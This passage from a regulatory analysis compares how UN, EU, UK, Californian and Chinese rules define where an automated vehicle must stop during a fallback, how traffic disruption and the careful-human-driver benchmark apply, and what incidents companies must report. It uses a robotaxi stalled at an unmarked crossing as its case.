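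The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that they rely more on the company's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring of the cars in service. His remarks are in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), on a website that summarises the drafting papers. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that there is no single performance figure that every system must reach.

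This approach suits unusual junctions, because no regulator could write a test for every layout. But much depends on who reads the safety case. In comments on the draft, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The UN text provides for a review of the safety case and confirmatory tests, whereas the United States mostly lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles and investigates once they are on the road.

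### Fallback under the UN rules

The UN rules separate automated driving features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from features that don't, such as those in robotaxis. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the car software company AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle that needs a fallback user must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody takes over.

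The rules are much more specific about when a car must reach this condition than about what the condition looks like. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which contains proposed guidance, explains that the rules don't fix the process or the end state. The car is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights. The document lists four possible end states without ranking them: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot.

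When a car leaves its operational design domain, both types of feature must meet a stricter aim, which is to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules, SAE International wrote in a drafting paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). An earlier version of the guidance suggested that a driverless feature could meet a lower standard, and SAE proposed correcting it. The stop by a Waymo car that blocked a causeway ramp in Miami, apparently at the edge of its service area, would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

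The final changes to the global text, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also require the safety case to explain how a feature handles failures, including how it falls back, what backup systems it has, and whether it removes some automated functions. An annex gives a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared for the fallback, the same limit that kept the robotaxi safe from the driver two seconds behind in the earlier example.

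The robotaxi at the unmarked crossing doesn't fit these clauses well. In a September 2026 paper, the UK discusses why a car may need to reach a mitigated risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the reasons as collisions, faults, remote termination (someone switching the feature off from a distance), leaving the domain, and a person failing to take over. Failing to understand a junction inside the domain isn't on the list, though the list may not be complete. Other parts of the rules have to deal with that case.

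### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

In February 2020, an earlier UN group chose "minimal risk manoeuvre" over "minimum risk manoeuvre" because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best available solutions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). "Minimum" would suggest a single lowest level of risk that every car could reach.

The term "mitigated risk condition" appears in the title of a proposal dated 18 February 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025). The list gives no reason for the new term. In May 2026, the drafters were still replacing leftover uses of "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

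The most likely reason extends the one the drafters gave in 2020. Calling a stop "minimal risk" suggests that nothing safer was possible, while "mitigated" suggests only that the car reduced the risk. The new term is more accurate for a car that has lost most of its systems on a bridge. But it is also easier to satisfy, and a company could use it for a stop in the conflict area that a better system would have avoided. Whether it weakens the rules in practice will depend on how strictly authorities apply the clauses on traffic and on the human driver.

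### Blocking traffic and obeying the police

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of UN Regulation 185 deals with unreasonable disruption to traffic. In April 2026, the UK proposed guidance to clarify that a car can't avoid all disruption. Under the proposal, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises it, a car may join traffic from a ramp, slow for a traffic light, or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even if others have to change speed.

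A robotaxi that waits four minutes to turn left because oncoming traffic never lets up is probably within the rule. The robotaxi at the unmarked crossing waits just as long with no traffic blocking it, which looks much more like unreasonable disruption. The UK's examples concern normal driving, so authorities will have to decide how long a stall can last before it becomes unreasonable. They could start with California's two-minute threshold.

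Under UK-proposed guidance from the same session, a system must also have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic, such as to pull over, give way or avoid a road. These instructions may come by light, siren, spoken message or written sign. The company may also use strategies outside the driving system, such as remote staff or letting the officer drive the car.

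That flexibility makes sense for a car that has already stopped. It wouldn't have prevented Waymo's May 2026 crash at a junction where an officer was directing traffic, because the car seems to have treated the junction as clear, so nothing would have prompted it to request help.

### The competent and careful human driver

The UN rules require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This may be the most useful clause for judging the robotaxi at the unmarked crossing, because it applies whether or not the system has a fault or has reached the limit of its operating domain. A careful driver who didn't recognise the layout would slow down before it, work out where the exits were, and cross. If still unsure halfway across, the driver would normally creep to the far side rather than stand in the middle for four minutes.

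It is less clear how a company would prove that its car meets the benchmark. The UK proposed guidance that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this level of safety, taking account of national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two possible approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour.

Comparing a robotaxi with the reference driver in UN Regulation 157 shows whether it should have avoided a collision, but not whether it should have kept moving. A behaviour-based comparison can include needless stops. In an invented example, careful drivers stop needlessly in a conflict area for over 30 seconds once in 100,000 crossings, and a robotaxi does so once in 10,000. The robotaxi is ten times worse on that measure, even if it never crashes.

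AUTOCRYPT describes the benchmark as preventing foreseeable and avoidable deaths and injuries. On that reading, a stall that hurts nobody may not count as a failure, though one that delays an ambulance might.

Consumer Reports supports a human benchmark but considers it insufficient without objective criteria. It wants manufacturers to be able to show that they comply, and NHTSA to be able to check when something goes wrong. The criticism is fair, because two companies could both claim to match a careful driver after comparing their cars with different drivers on different roads. An authority could prevent this by requiring every company to report the same few behaviours, including needless stops in junctions.

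### What companies must report

The UN rules still apply once a car is on the road. According to Consumer Reports, manufacturers must notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send further reports soon after significant events, and report broader trends periodically.

One reportable occurrence is a system's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that a company doesn't have to report under this heading if its car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way to the stop (paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The regulation also doesn't define an unsafe stopping place.

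SAE was asking for guidance that matched the text and didn't mean this as a criticism, but its request exposes a serious gap. The company can treat the fallback as a success if the software classifies the car's four-minute stop at the unmarked crossing as a mitigated risk condition, but it might have to report a failure if the software is still searching for a path during the same stop.

The stop could still be reportable as a performance issue that creates an unreasonable risk. SAE proposed that the frequency and severity of such issues should determine whether they are reportable. Under that test, a single four-minute stall without a crash might not need reporting, but repeated stalls on one turn, like those in Culver City, would be harder to exclude. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a later proposal that would include events "beyond expected variability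 or acceptable degradation". A company that expects occasional stalls might argue that they fall within both limits.

The rules also require cars to store data for investigators, and the June 2026 amendments make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a recorded event. The images should show what happened in most crashes, but in a stall they would show only the car coming to rest, not what traffic did over the next four minutes. The UK has listed recording and reporting after a mitigated risk condition among the questions still to settle.

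In the United States, NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report certain crashes. Consumer Reports wants those reports to include whether the car was outside its domain, whether it had begun a minimal risk condition, whether remote staff were involved, and how many miles the fleet had driven. These details would help explain crashes that happen during a fallback. But crash reports would still omit stalls that don't lead to a crash, so recording those would require a separate duty to report stalls.

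### Binding rules on where to stop

UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions. If the driver doesn't take over within 10 seconds of a request, the car may slow to a stop in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Later amendments allow lane changes. Stopping in the lane is a tolerable default for a system that never has to handle junctions, but it would be a poor rule for robotaxis.

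As adopted in 2022, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires that a fully automated vehicle stop in the safest possible place, given traffic and the road, if it can't continue. It may leave only once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. Under the preamble, manufacturers must also document that their system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. "Safest possible" demands more than "reduced risk", because an authority can ask where else the car could have gone. For the working robotaxi at the crossing, an obvious answer is the far side of the junction.

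The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself "safely and legally", by which it means to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. Ministers must also write a statement of safety principles, with the aim of making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't list stopping places. Under these general standards, a stop in the middle of a junction would count as part of how the car drives, whether or not it was labelled a fallback in the car's software.

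A California statute passed in 2024 allows police, from July 2026, to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency services can also mark off an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This helps with cars that can still move, but a robotaxi that has stalled because it can't find a path won't necessarily find one when ordered to leave.

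China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, gives the most explicit order of preference for where a car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

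| Rule | Where the car should stop | The stalled robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In its lane, or elsewhere if it can change lanes | Not covered, since the system doesn't drive through junctions |
| UN Regulation 185 | No fixed end state; a safe location after leaving the domain | Probably a matter of traffic disruption and the human benchmark |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The safest possible place | Hard to justify if the car could have driven clear |
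| UK Automated Vehicles Act | No list | Part of whether the car drives safely and legally |
| California's 2024 statute | Out of an area that emergency services mark off | Police can issue a notice if it breaks a traffic rule |
| China's GB 44721 | A safe area or the roadside, with the lane for severe failures | Hard to justify, because nothing has failed |

China's order of preference depends on how severe a failure is, so it is strict for a working car once a fallback begins. Like the EU's rule, though, it applies only to a manoeuvre the car has started. If the software never starts one and the car stands in the junction, a company could argue that the stopping rule doesn't apply. The UK's approach avoids this problem but gives engineers less guidance on what to build.

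The United States has no equivalent federal rule yet. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on work zones, emergency responders and remote assistance. It is taking comments until the end of July 2027.

### Is a stop in a live lane good enough?

Critics of the minimal risk condition object that a car can satisfy the definition by stopping in a lane of moving traffic. The UN guidance does list stopping in the lane as an example. Calling this "minimal" risk gives the public a false impression and gives companies little reason to build a car that can do better.

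Defenders of a flexible definition reply that no fixed list of safe places could cover every road. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, an entry in an industry glossary, gives two cases. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and slow gently to a stop. A slow shuttle in a city with a damaged front lidar might have to halt at once. A rule requiring the shuttle to reach the kerb would force it to drive there with impaired sensing. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over is a stronger example, because stopping in the lane would have been far safer.

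The reply is a good argument against a fixed list, but a regulator could require an order of preference instead. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed a hierarchy that runs from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or even the front of a hospital emergency department. It also proposed that J3016 define an "attainable" and an "expected" minimal risk condition. Presumably the first is what a damaged car can still manage, and the second is what people should be able to expect of it. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* also argues for hierarchies because a system can degrade in many ways.

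Under a hierarchy, whenever a car stopped in a conflict area, the company would have to show why it couldn't safely reach anywhere better. That would be easy for a car that had lost its steering or might have a person underneath it. For the robotaxi at the unmarked crossing, which had working brakes, steering and sensors, the company would have to admit that its driving policy couldn't find a way across. An authority needs to learn about this weakness more than any other, but the present definitions allow the stop to count as successful.

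The UN drafters are still working on the subject, under a plan that runs to 2028. The UK's September 2026 paper leaves open how to define a mitigated risk condition, how to assess its risk, and what the car must do afterwards. A second UK paper raises the possibility of new requirements for a car whose expected remote support doesn't arrive, as may have happened to the robotaxis in Wuhan. Japan has proposed considering whether end-to-end models need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to tell why such a model did what it did.
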